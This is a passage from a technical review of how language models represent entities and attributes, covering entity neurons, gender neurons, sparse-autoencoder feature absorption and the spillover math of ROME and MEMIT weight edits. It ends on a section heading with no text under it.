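Identity may be easier to find than an attribute. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it. The title alludes to the idea from neuroscience that the brain might have a cell for one's grandmother. They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of the name. After standardising each activity against 399 generic prompts, they calculated

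score = (average activity)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

and took the neuron with the highest score. A good candidate is thus both strongly and consistently active. The score can be unstable, since Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity and a neuron whose two activities happen to coincide gets a very high score.

They did this for 200 popular entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open 28-layer model from Alibaba, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. For most variants of "Barack Obama", including misspellings, the search returned the same neuron in layer 2. The same was true of "FBI" and its full form, and of "Paris" in several scripts. These neurons therefore don't depend on one exact string of tokens.

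To test whether the model uses the neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activity by a negative number, which reverses what the neuron writes to the residual stream. With the Obama neuron at −3 times its normal activity, a score for the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, this kind of test substantially reduced recall for the neuron's own entity, and the model otherwise kept working.

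They also tried the reverse, supplying an entity that the prompt doesn't mention. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and then set the entity's neuron to a chosen strength. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was there, counting an answer as correct if it began with one of the five most probable tokens. The right neuron restored 63.3% of the answers. A neuron belonging to another entity restored 1.8%, as did the average vector by itself.

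The 63.3% is probably somewhat too high, because Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, but that choice is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Using the top five neurons instead of one hardly helped. Results were much weaker in other models, which is a bigger limitation. The last column counts entities for which the injected neurons brought the answer to at least 30% of its usual probability and clearly above the controls.

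| Model | Neurons that passed the silencing test, out of 200 | Successful injections among those |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Among neurons that passed the first test, injection worked about as often in OLMo-7B as in Qwen2.5-7B, but reversing a neuron in OLMo-7B also affected the control entity. The other models may spread an entity's identity over several neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss.

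### Local identity and a spread-out category

At first sight, these neurons seem to conflict with the evidence that entities share directions. But a neuron that responds only to the Beatles can still write a vector that has much in common with what other neurons write:

output of the Beatles neuron = musical group + British + rock + remainder (Beatles)

output of the Stones neuron = musical group + British + rock + remainder (Stones)

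Here each band has its own neuron, but hundreds of neurons write the category direction as part of their output, so no single neuron represents musical groups in general. Silencing the Beatles neuron removes the category for the Beatles but does not affect the Rolling Stones. This is only one possible arrangement, because Yona and colleagues did not examine the output vectors in this way. The neuron might instead write little more than the band's identity, and later layers might look up the category.

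The search results suggest that identity has its own neurons, since nearly every one of the 82 places in the set had its own top neuron. The search compares a neuron's activity on an entity with its activity on generic prompts, not on other entities, so a neuron for cities in general could have ranked first for dozens of places. The set also included three bands, Oasis, Nine Inch Nails and The Band. Each had a different top neuron, but only the one for Oasis passed the silencing test.

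The exceptions are pairs with similar names. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid had the same top neuron, as did Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Madrid and the club belong to different categories, so their shared last word probably explains the match, just as the ending ".1" may explain the match between the two operating systems in GPT-J's first layer. Editing this neuron to change Madrid would presumably change the club too.

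An entity neuron is also not useful for changing a single attribute, because silencing it affects everything the model can recall about the entity. To change only the name of Obama's wife, Yona and colleagues instead optimised a whole vector to add at the neuron's layer, with a penalty for disturbing six other facts about him. They reported only this case.

### Gender in many words at once

Many words depend on the same neurons for gender. Some, such as "sister", have a gender in their meaning, while others, such as "nurse", have only a stereotyped one. Several methods for reducing bias in language models search for the neurons behind stereotyped answers and silence them. This works only if the model represents stereotyped gender separately from the gender in a word's meaning.

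Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested this in *GKnow* by running the attribution search on prompts that ask for the gender of a stereotyped subject, such as a "nurturing person", and silencing the highest-scoring neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They then measured the probability of the expected gender as a share of the combined probability of the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word.

| Neurons silenced | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
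| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Top 10 | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| Top 50 | 47.0% | 79.9% |
| 50 random neurons | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Top 50 that the search found only for stereotyped prompts | 68.0% | 91.8% |

Silencing 50 neurons weakened the stereotypes by 21 points, but it also lowered performance by 12 points on words such as "sister", where the expected answer is correct. When Veloso and Schütze left out every neuron that also turned up for the other kinds of gender prompt (last row), silencing the rest had almost no effect, and the model's preferred answers didn't change at all. So the neurons whose silencing weakened the stereotypes were the ones the model also used for factual gender.

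In OLMo-7B, setting the neurons to their average activity instead of zero gave an even worse tradeoff between reducing stereotyped answers and preserving factual ones. With the top 50 neurons, the expected answer fell from 63.7% to 49.8% on stereotyped prompts and from 90.1% to 57.5% on factual ones. On a benchmark of only stereotyped prompts, both models would have appeared to improve.

Some of the shared neurons have a clear function. Veloso and Schütze multiplied each neuron's output vector by the model's unembedding vectors to see which words it promotes. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B pushes the output towards "spokesman" and "handsome" and away from "she", "her" and "woman". The search found this neuron for prompts with gendered names, gendered nouns and stereotyped occupations. In effect, it writes along a single male–female direction in all three cases.

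The model may still separate stereotype from meaning in earlier layers, where "nurse" and "sister" could be represented quite differently. A neuron in the last layer is close to the output, and it may simply promote an answer word, like the neurons that promoted the letters B and C. Veloso and Schütze also compared circuits, which are the smallest sets of connections between a model's parts that reproduce most of its behaviour on a task. On average, the circuit for one kind of gender prompt reproduced 77% of the behaviour on prompts that asked for the same kind of answer and 73% on prompts that asked for another kind. The difference is small, but it suggests that some of the overlap comes from producing the answer. Either way, anyone who silences these neurons to edit one word also changes the answers for the others.

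### Ranges of activity

If a neuron responds to several concepts, one option is to intervene only when its activity is at a level typical of the target concept. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that a neuron's activities for one concept often form a bell-shaped distribution that overlaps little with its distributions for other concepts. They propose linking a concept to a range of a neuron's activity, and report that intervening on ranges does much less damage to other concepts and to the model in general than intervening on whole neurons.

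Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, give figures for Gemma-2-2B. They use "neuron" for a coordinate of a layer's vector, as in RAVEL, and not for a unit of an MLP. When they took the 80 most active coordinates for each of 14 topics in a dataset of encyclopaedia entries, nearly 9% were common to all 14. They then compared five ways of removing one concept at a time from the model, including these three:

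- Full masking sets the coordinates that matter for the concept to zero on every input.
- Range masking does so only when the activity is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the concept.
- Their own method estimates how likely it is that an activity came from the concept, and reduces the activity in proportion.

They measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. Range masking was hardly more selective than full masking, and both scored between 0.04 and 0.17 across five datasets. But it did far less harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Full masking raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 11 to 24 points, while range masking raised it by 0.7 to 2.3. The third method raised it by less than 0.6 on all five datasets. It was clearly more selective on two of them, but less selective than full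 masking on two others.

Ranges help to choose which inputs an intervention affects, but not which of an input's attributes. In the four-neuron layer, neuron 1 has an activity of 1 for the Beatles, 0 for the Miles Davis Quintet, and ½ for both the folk trio and the rock critic. A rule that acts only near 1 would therefore change only the Beatles, even though neuron 1 doesn't distinguish the trio from the critic. For the Beatles, however, silencing the neuron still halves "musical group" along with "rock". The concepts in these datasets were mostly alternatives, such as news about sport or about business, whereas an entity has a genre and a category at the same time.

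### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem by replacing neurons with learned directions, and they do separate concepts better. In the same experiments by Fereidouni and colleagues, their method's selectivity on the 14 encyclopaedia topics rose from 0.11 with the model's own coordinates to 0.40 with an autoencoder of 65,000 features. But the features still weren't fully specific. With 16,000 features, about 18% of the most active ones were common to all four word classes tested, including nouns and verbs, compared with 38% for the original coordinates.

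Autoencoders also have a problem of their own with categories, which researchers call feature absorption. Training rewards an autoencoder for reproducing the model's vectors accurately with as little total feature activity as possible. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vector for the Beatles is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1:

the Beatles = musical group + remainder

An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs both features, with a total activity of 2. If its Beatles feature instead points along the whole sum, that feature alone reproduces the vector exactly, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours this version because it is just as accurate and has lower total activity. The musical-group feature then has to stay off for the Beatles, or the reconstruction would contain the category twice.

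The result is a musical-group feature that is active for most bands but not for the Beatles. Someone who looked only at this feature would conclude that the model doesn't represent the Beatles as a musical group. Silencing it to remove the category would leave the Beatles' category in place. Replacing the Beatles feature to change the band's identity would also remove its category. The model hasn't changed in any of these cases, and a linear probe could still find the shared direction.

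Absorption should be most likely for famous entities. An autoencoder has a limited number of features, so it can give one to the Beatles but not to every local band. The remaining bands still have to be represented by the general musical-group feature, which could then look like a feature for obscure bands. A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily help, because it has room for more features as specific as "the Beatles". One remedy is to train dictionaries of several sizes nested inside each other. The smallest has to reproduce the vectors by itself and has no room for individual bands, so it tends to keep general features such as "musical group", which the larger ones can build on.

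## How a weight edit reaches other entities

ROME and its successors change a whole matrix in an MLP layer, so they don't need a list of neurons for an attribute. How much an edit to the Beatles affects the Rolling Stones depends on the overlap between the two bands' keys (the neuron activations at the last token of each name), and a short calculation gives the amount.

### Writing one fact into a layer

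Call the layer's second matrix W, so that the value for a key k is Wk. Meng and colleagues model W as a least-squares fit, meaning that no other matrix comes closer to mapping every stored key to its value. To change one fact, ROME replaces W with W + D, where D has to meet two conditions:

- The edited subject's key k* must return the new value v*. In symbols, Dk* = r, where r = v* − Wk* is the change to the subject's value.
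- The sum of ‖Dk‖² over all stored keys must be as small as possible. Since W already fits the old pairs as well as it can, this sum is exactly the error that the edit adds.

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns these conditions into the equation DC = Λk*ᵀ. Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over the stored keys, which records how strongly the neurons are active separately and together, and Λ is a vector still to be found. Multiplying by the inverse of C and choosing Λ so that Dk* = r gives the edit:

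D = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Nobody knows which keys training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. They average k* over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. They use gradient descent to find v*, an output that makes the new answer probable. A penalty on changes to how the model continues "The Beatles is a" is meant to keep the subject's category while the genre changes. This protects the edited band's category but doesn't protect the other bands.

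MEMIT, a successor to ROME, writes many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the strict first condition with a compromise that minimises the total error over old and new facts:

D = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the changes those keys should receive. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old facts count. In GPT-J, MEMIT spreads each change over layers 3 to 8.

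### The share that reaches another key

To see what a ROME edit does to another entity with key kⱼ, multiply D by that key:

Dkⱼ = p × r, with p = (k*ᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The other entity receives the same change as the edited one, scaled by p. An edit that pushes the Beatles towards jazz can push the Stones towards jazz or away from it, depending on the sign of p, but never in an unrelated direction. A single MEMIT edit has a different strength, but its effect on the other entity's key is still p times its effect on the edited entity's key.

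This p is the coefficient that Hu and colleagues calculated for pairs of subjects. It is a normalised dot product of the two keys after whitening, which multiplies each key by C^(−1/2) and so shrinks it along the directions in which keys are usually large. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change p, so only the relative sizes of the directions matter. The coefficient also depends on which entity is edited. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, editing Vladimir Mayakovsky passes on 98% of the change to Vladimir Bukovsky, but editing Bukovsky passes on 87% to Mayakovsky.

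After n edits, the changes add up:

total change for kⱼ = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Each edit has its own p and r, and r is measured after the previous edits. Later edits can also disturb the facts that earlier ones wrote. When Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it lost them.

They conclude that this interference accumulates linearly, but that is the worst case, in which all the changes point the same way. If every p is 0.01, the interference from 100 edits then adds up to one full edit. If the changes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to roughly a tenth of one edit.

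### The two bands in numbers

The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Give the two bands keys with three coordinates, the first for the category "musical group" and the others for what is particular to each band:

Beatles = (0.8, 0.6, 0)

Stones = (0.8, 0, 0.6)

Without whitening, C is the identity matrix. Both keys have length 1, so p is their dot product, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This means 64% of the change to the Beatles reaches the Stones.

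Now suppose that the category axis is common in the reference text, so that C = diag(25, 1, 1). Whitening divides the first coordinate by 5, which turns the keys into (0.16, 0.6, 0) and (0.16, 0, 0.6). Then

p = 0.0256 / (0.0256 + 0.36) = 0.066

and about 7% of the change reaches the Stones. The table shows how the result depends on the first entry of C.

| Size of the category axis in the reference text, relative to the other axes | Share of the edit that reaches the Stones |
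| --- | --- |
| 25 | 7% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 1 | 64% |
| ¼ | 88% |

Whitening doesn't reduce spillover along a direction that only a few entities share. If that direction is rarer in the reference text than the bands' individual directions, whitening increases the spillover. It isn't obvious where "musical group" belongs in this table. In the co-occurrence theory, broad categories had the strongest directions, but that theory was about a vocabulary of nouns in which each word counted once. C is an average over running text, where most tokens have nothing to do with bands, so a direction can be prominent among names and still be rare on Wikipedia as a whole.

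A partial change doesn't necessarily alter an answer. Suppose the layer returns +1 for rock and −1 for jazz, and the model answers according to the sign. The edit changes the Beatles from +1 to −1, so r is −2. Without whitening, the Stones' value falls to 1 − 1.28 = −0.28, and the model answers that they are a jazz band. With the 7% share, their value falls only to 0.87, and the model still answers rock. A specificity test that checks only which answer is more probable would miss this smaller change.

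However, the damage accumulates. If other rock bands are edited into jazz bands one after another, each with the same 7% overlap, the Stones change sign at the eleventh edit. Solving for all the edits at once delays this only to the fifteenth, because the edits all make the same change, and the smallest weight update that makes it for many bands acts along the axis they share.

An edit can also include a requirement to leave another entity unchanged. To give the Beatles their new value and leave the Stones exactly as they were, D has to use only the part of the Beatles' key that is perpendicular to the Stones' key. Without whitening, this makes the change to the weights 30% larger, but a third band with the same category coordinate receives only 39% of the Beatles' change in value instead of 64%.

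*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* gives the general rule. If the edit's key has cosine similarity d with a key that must stay fixed, and the size of D can be at most B, then

size of r ≤ B × (length of the edited key) × √(1 − d²)

At d = 0.64 the square root is 0.77, which gives the extra 30%. At d = 0.99 it is 0.14, so the same edit needs a change about seven times as large. At d = 1 no edit can separate the two keys. In tests of five editing methods on GPT-J, the same paper found that facts meant to stay fixed changed more often when their keys were closer to the edited key. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the keys.

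### What the two Vladimirs have in common

Hu and colleagues tested 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families and found some overlap, mostly slight, among their 128 subjects in every layer of every model. Overlap was smaller in larger models. In the first layer, the twentieth-largest value of p was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J.

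For the two Vladimirs, p is close to 1 in that layer, which explains why an edit to Mayakovsky's native language also changes Bukovsky's. The shared first name cannot be the cause, because GPT-J runs the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel on the same input. The first MLP layer therefore receives only the vector of the current token, with nothing from the tokens before it, so two names that end in the same token have exactly the same key there.

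That fits the list of closest pairs. In GPT-J, seven pairs have a p of 1.00, and the next highest value is 0.13. One of the seven is the University of Washington paired with itself, from two different sentences. Two more are Afghanistan with the Kingdom of Afghanistan and Croatia with the Independent State of Croatia. The others are these:

- Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky
- Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov and Nikolay Nekrasov
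- Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud
- Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1

In all four, the names end in the same letters or digits, presumably in the same token. Only the Vladimirs share a first name.

In GPT-2, attention comes before the MLP, so the first name can influence the key, but it doesn't seem to add much. In GPT-2 Small, Trabaud and Rambaud score 0.97 or 0.90, depending on which man someone edits, and the Vladimirs score 0.98 or 0.87.

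Shared endings also complicate the finding that larger models have less overlap. Hu and colleagues summarise each layer by its kurtosis, a measure of how sharply a distribution peaks and how heavy its tails are, and treat a higher value as a sign of less overlap. But a few pairs with a p of exactly 1 raise the kurtosis on their own. In GPT-J's first layer, the seven pairs make up 14 of the 16,256 values. If the others followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, these 14 would raise the kurtosis from 3 to about 540. The fall in the twentieth-largest value is better evidence for the trend, although GPT-J differs from the GPT-2 models in design as well as size.

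The editing methods also do not change the first layer. By the middle layers, attention has added information from the earlier parts of the name, so a shared ending should matter less and shared meaning more. Hu and colleagues found lower kurtosis in later layers, which they interpret as more overlap. However, they list individual pairs only for the first layer, and none of the closest pairs there are bands. Their measurements show that p is often far from zero, but not how much of it comes from a shared category.

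### Paraphrases need the overlap too

An edit also has to reach the same subject in other sentences, and whether it does depends on the same coefficient, p. The key for the Beatles varies a little with the text before the name, so a paraphrase gets the new genre only if p between its key and the edited key is close to 1. Reducing p for other bands is therefore useful only if p stays high for other mentions of the Beatles.

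Whitening can make an edit less consistent when a prompt is reworded. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the keys for one subject in a statement, a question and an instruction had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, while the keys for different subjects averaged about 0.04. Whitening multiplies keys by the inverse of their covariance matrix C, which magnifies directions that are rare in ordinary text, including some of the small differences between a statement and a question. A change of wording shifted the edit's output by 26.1 on average with the usual C, and by 17.4 when the identity matrix replaced it.

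Whether that matters depends on how large a shift it takes to undo the new fact. The limit was about 93 for a single edited fact, which left plenty of room. It was about 23 when several new facts about one subject had to share one value vector, and those edits failed on instructions. Facts about one subject have the same key, so p between them is 1 and the layer can't return a separate value for each. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) calls this a key collision.

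Liu and colleagues conclude that whitening is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular without it. But an average of 0.04 over different subjects is weak evidence about related subjects. In the two-band example, removing whitening raises the share of the edit that reaches the Stones from 7% to 64%. Their finding also conflicts with the angles that Hu and colleagues measured in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where keys tended towards right angles only after whitening. The two studies used different models and possibly different layers, so both results may hold.

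Two other papers suggest that edits depend closely on the form of the name. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that a subject's keys in the original and rephrased prompts become less similar in deeper layers, and that ROME's generality falls along with this similarity. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) split the same prompts into tokens in 30 unusual ways. Of these versions, 70.1% produced the old answer before a MEMIT edit and 43.8% still did afterward. If the edit acts through a key at the last token of the name, a different split can produce a different key, so the edit has much less effect.

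### Is thirteen edits the limit?

Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, that no method can make many edits that are both local and general. Guo puts the limit for Llama-2 7B at about 13 edits and recommends retraining after that.

The argument assumes superposition, with n features in fewer than n dimensions (d). Each feature has a key, and any two keys overlap by roughly c/√d. In Guo's terms, a general edit gives the edited key exactly its new value, and a local edit leaves all other keys' values unchanged. The proof has three steps:

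1. The smallest change that gives one key its new value also changes the value of every other key by roughly c/√d times the size of the edit.
2. Anyone can add a correction that cancels these side effects without affecting the edited key. But there are n − 1 effects to cancel and only d − 1 dimensions in which to do it, so about 1 − d/n of the interference remains.
3. The interference adds up from edit to edit until it passes a tolerance τ.

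With η for the average size of an edit, the number of edits is

K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − d/n))

For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, n/d = 2.1, c = 1.10, η = 0.87 and τ = 0.1, which gives 12.8.

The conclusion is right that no edit can be perfectly local if the other keys span the whole space, because only the zero matrix leaves all of them unchanged. The limit of 13 edits is much less certain. Guo chose τ to match the point at which the model measurably forgets quiz facts, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the limit from 6 to 19. The formula also adds the interference linearly, but Guo's proof assumes the edits are independent, in which case their effects partly cancel. Using the proof's expression for their variance with the same constants gives a limit of about 85 edits.

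The dimension of 4,096 is also questionable, because it is the width of Llama-2 7B's residual stream, while ROME's keys are inputs to the second MLP matrix and have 11,008 dimensions. The keys for 2.1 × 4,096, or about 8,600, features would fit into that space without crowding, and Guo's proof allows perfectly local edits in that case. The model surely stores more than 8,600 facts, so this doesn't show that local edits are possible, only that the constants don't describe the matrix that editing methods change.

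Guo's experiments show early damage. The table gives the share of edits that worked and the share of 5,000 quiz facts that Llama-2 7B retained.

| Edits | ROME, success | ROME, retained | MEMIT, success | MEMIT, retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 90.8% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 90.7% | 84.1% | 92.8% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 84.9% | 74.3% | 89.2% | 83.7% |
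| 50 | 76.2% | 58.1% | 84.1% | 72.9% |

ROME's retention fell below 90% between 10 and 15 edits, close to the prediction. For MEMIT, which changed three layers, the formula predicted this drop at 38 edits, but retention was already below 90% at 25.

Other tests of ROME also found early failures. In GPT-J, it worked well for up to 10 edits and got worse from 32. But *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced its collapse to the code, which used two different kinds of key vector where the derivation has one. The denominator in the formula for D should be the overlap of a key with itself, which can't be close to zero for an ordinary key. The code used the overlap of two different keys, which can be close to zero and make the change to the weights enormous. A version that used one kind of key throughout kept its editing performance much better, so at least part of ROME's early failure was not caused by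 crowded features.

MEMIT's results for larger numbers of edits are hard to reconcile with a limit of 13. These are scores on CounterFact:

| Model | Editing | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | none | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J | ROME, 10,000 edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 7.8 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
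| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT, 2,000 edits | 94.6 | 69.6 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT, 2,000 edits | 99.5 | 92.5 | 83.6 |

The GPT-J rows come from Meng and colleagues, and the two rows with 2,000 edits come from Yu and colleagues. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) measured the unedited Llama-3-8B in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. Llama-3-8B has the same width as Llama-2 7B, so Guo's formula with the same constants would also give it 13 edits. After 2,000 edits, its specificity was about one point below the unedited model's. Generality was the weaker score, which could indicate a tradeoff, but Qwen2.5-7B scored well on all three measures.

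Specificity is a more lenient test than Guo's because the model passes whenever the old answer is still more probable than the new one. The zsRE benchmark comes closer to testing retention, since the model has to produce the right answer to an unrelated question. GPT-J scored 27.0 on it before editing and 26.6 after 10,000 MEMIT edits. The edits inserted true facts, some of which the model already knew, so they probably required smaller changes than CounterFact's false facts.

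Guo also extends the formula to larger updates, for which the limit grows in proportion to the number of layers edited and to the rank of the update, meaning the number of independent directions it can change. In Guo's tests, updates of rank 10 allowed 89 edits. A MEMIT update for 2,000 facts can have a rank of up to 2,000, so the extended formula would permit it. This removes the contradiction, but because the limit now grows with the size of the batch, it no longer supports the advice to retrain after 13 edits.

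Guo's average also comes from cases unlike that of the two bands. With the thesis's constants, one edit changes a randomly chosen feature by about 0.9% of the edit's size. That change comes from crowding among unrelated features, and a band that shares a category direction with the edited one could change by many times as much. CounterFact's edits involve many relations and many new answers, so much of their interference can cancel. Less would cancel in a long series of edits that all turn rock bands into jazz bands.

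At least some methods have a limit on how many edits they can make reliably. Suresh and Hariharan tested AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that ordinary keys hardly use. In Llama-3-8B, its efficacy was 99% after 2,000 edits and 49% after 5,000. In GPT-J, efficacy fell to 48% after 5,000 edits but was back at 98% after 10,000, and they could not say whether the recovery was real or an evaluation error.

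## Editing experiments on facts that share a category or template

If edits interfere through overlapping keys, a batch of edits to similar facts should fail more often than an equally large batch of unrelated ones. Yu and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3-8B. They used Gemini 3 to write 200 facts of the form "The capital of X is Y", half in French and half in Chinese. As a control, they drew 100 facts at random from zsRE, which covers many relations and kinds of subject, and translated them into both languages. MEMIT had these success rates:

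| Group | MEMIT success |
| --- | --- |
| Unrelated facts | 86% |
| 100 capitals in French | 71% |
| 100 capitals in Chinese | 64% |
| 50 capitals in French and 50 in Chinese | 56% |

AlphaEdit's success rate fell in a similar way.

The number of edits can't explain the drop, because MEMIT succeeded on about 87% of English zsRE facts in the same model whether Yu and colleagues made 2,000 edits or 5,000. With 100 facts per group, the gap between 86% and 71% is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. The order of the three capital groups is much less certain, since each differs from the next by only about one standard error. Mixing languages may also lower success on its own. MEMIT succeeded on 77% of 1,600 edits from a version of zsRE in Chinese and English, whose facts share no category.

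### Three things the capitals have in common

The capital facts all have a country as their subject, concern the same attribute and use the same sentence template. All three vary in the control group, so the comparison can't show whether category, relation or wording causes the drop. The answers to the capital facts are also all cities, and the two sets come from different sources.

In a weight edit, the subject's category affects the key, because related names produce similar neuron activities. The relation mainly affects the value, which here has to make a city's name probable. The wording can affect the key only if it comes before the subject, because attention in these models reaches only earlier tokens. "The capital of" comes before the country in English and French, but the usual Chinese phrasing puts the country first. The Chinese facts did no better than the French ones, even though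 the template can't have made their keys more alike if it put the country first.

MEMIT's formula suggests how similar keys could lower success. Suppose that each country's key, whitened with C₀, has one part common to all countries and one part of its own, and let b be the squared length of the second part. For whatever distinguishes one edit from the others in the batch, such as the answer being Lima rather than Tokyo, the update delivers only this fraction of the requested change:

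b / (b + 1)

For illustration, suppose the keys have a squared length of 9. If they have nothing in common, b is 9 and the fraction is 90%. If 64% of the squared length is common to all the keys, as in the example of the two bands, b is 3.24 and the fraction falls to 76%. If 90% is common, it falls to 47%. Whatever all the edits have in common, such as the answer being a city, is still applied almost in full, so the edited model might name the wrong city. Counting how many of the wrong answers are other cities would be an easy way to check this.

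### A design that could tell them apart

A better experiment would vary the three factors separately, with batches like these:

| Batch | Category | Relation | Wording | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals, one template | same | same | same | The capital of Japan is…; The capital of Peru is… |
| Capitals, reworded | same | same | varied | The capital of Japan is…; Peru's seat of government is… |
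| Countries, various facts | same | varied | varied | The currency of Japan is…; Most people in Peru speak… |
| Origins of various things | varied | same | varied | Sushi comes from…; The Beatles' home country is… |
| One template, various things | varied | varied | same | The capital of Japan is…; The author of Dracula is… |
| Unrelated facts | varied | varied | varied | Sushi comes from…; The author of Dracula is… |

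The third batch should do about as badly as the first if category is the cause, and the fifth should if wording is the cause. All batches should have the same language and size and equally familiar subjects, and no subject should appear twice. The researchers should also edit each fact alone in a fresh copy of the model, because some facts may be harder to change, and without that baseline a hard fact looks the same as one that suffers from interference.

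Some indirect evidence suggests that sharing a relation does little harm by itself. *SetKE* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counted how many facts in editing datasets overlap. Of 10,000 facts in CounterFact, 9,376 have the same relation and the same answer as another fact, yet MEMIT's efficacy was high after 2,000 CounterFact edits in LLaMA-3-8B. However, that score may only measure whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. In zsRE, the source of the control group, about 81% of the facts share at most one element (subject, relation or answer) with another.

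### Several edits to one subject

Two edits to the same subject overlap almost completely, whatever the subject's category. CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject, so Duan, Duan and colleagues built a benchmark with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject, for *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025). The edits change attributes such as a person's citizenship, employer or date of birth.

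A pilot test on GPT-J kept the total number of MEMIT edits fixed and made one, two or three per subject. Scores for efficacy and paraphrases fell as the number of edits per subject rose. Specificity and the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed, so testing only neighbouring facts would have missed the problem.

They then compared edits to one subject with edits to different subjects, using six methods on three models and repeating each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a variant of MEMIT, did much worse when all the edits had the same subject. Fine-tuning, editing through knowledge neurons, and MEND, which trains small networks to propose weight changes, were hardly affected. But these three were less effective at editing in general, so their performance had less room to drop.

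In another test, the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one. Duan and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the keys for pairs of edits. When both edits had the same subject, the similarity was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

They conclude that later edits disturb earlier ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell when MEMIT made all the edits at once. In a batch, the key collision produces a compromise. With the same squared length of 9 and requested changes r₁ and r₂, MEMIT writes

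9/19 × (r₁ + r₂)

Each answer gets about 47% of its own change and 47% of the other's. This doesn't depend on a category and would happen even to a band that resembled no other entity.

### Questions with several correct answers

The overlap is greater still when two facts have the same subject and the same relation. If a model associates the Beatles with both rock and pop, an edit from rock to jazz should leave pop alone. Wei and colleagues built a dataset of such cases, with about 40,900 questions that each have at least three correct answers. These are the scores for GPT-J after 7,500 edits:

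| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT, one answer at a time | 67.5 | 56.0 | 47.7 |
| MEMIT, answers joined into one text | 82.3 | 64.0 | 40.3 |
| ROME, one answer at a time | 80.5 | 79.9 | 39.2 |
| ROME, answers joined into one text | 85.9 | 82.6 | 39.7 |
| SetKE | 90.1 | 90.8 | 53.8 |

SetKE pairs each target answer with one of the model's predictions to maximise total probability, then optimises one value vector for all the answers together. It writes that vector with MEMIT's formula, so most of its gain over MEMIT probably comes from having the layer produce one value for all the answers instead of several competing values. MEMIT's efficacy also rose by 15 points when it handled the answers jointly, though its specificity fell.

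Wei and colleagues also ran the knowledge-neuron search on 500 such cases in GPT-2 and report that facts with the same subject and relation use many of the same neurons. They show one example, with three facts. Such overlap is hard to avoid because the prompt is the same for all three facts. Every neuron therefore has the same activity each time, and the scores can differ only in how strongly each neuron affects each answer. The result fits the idea that these facts have one key, but it is weak evidence on whether facts about different bands depend on the same neurons.

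### Edits that should spread

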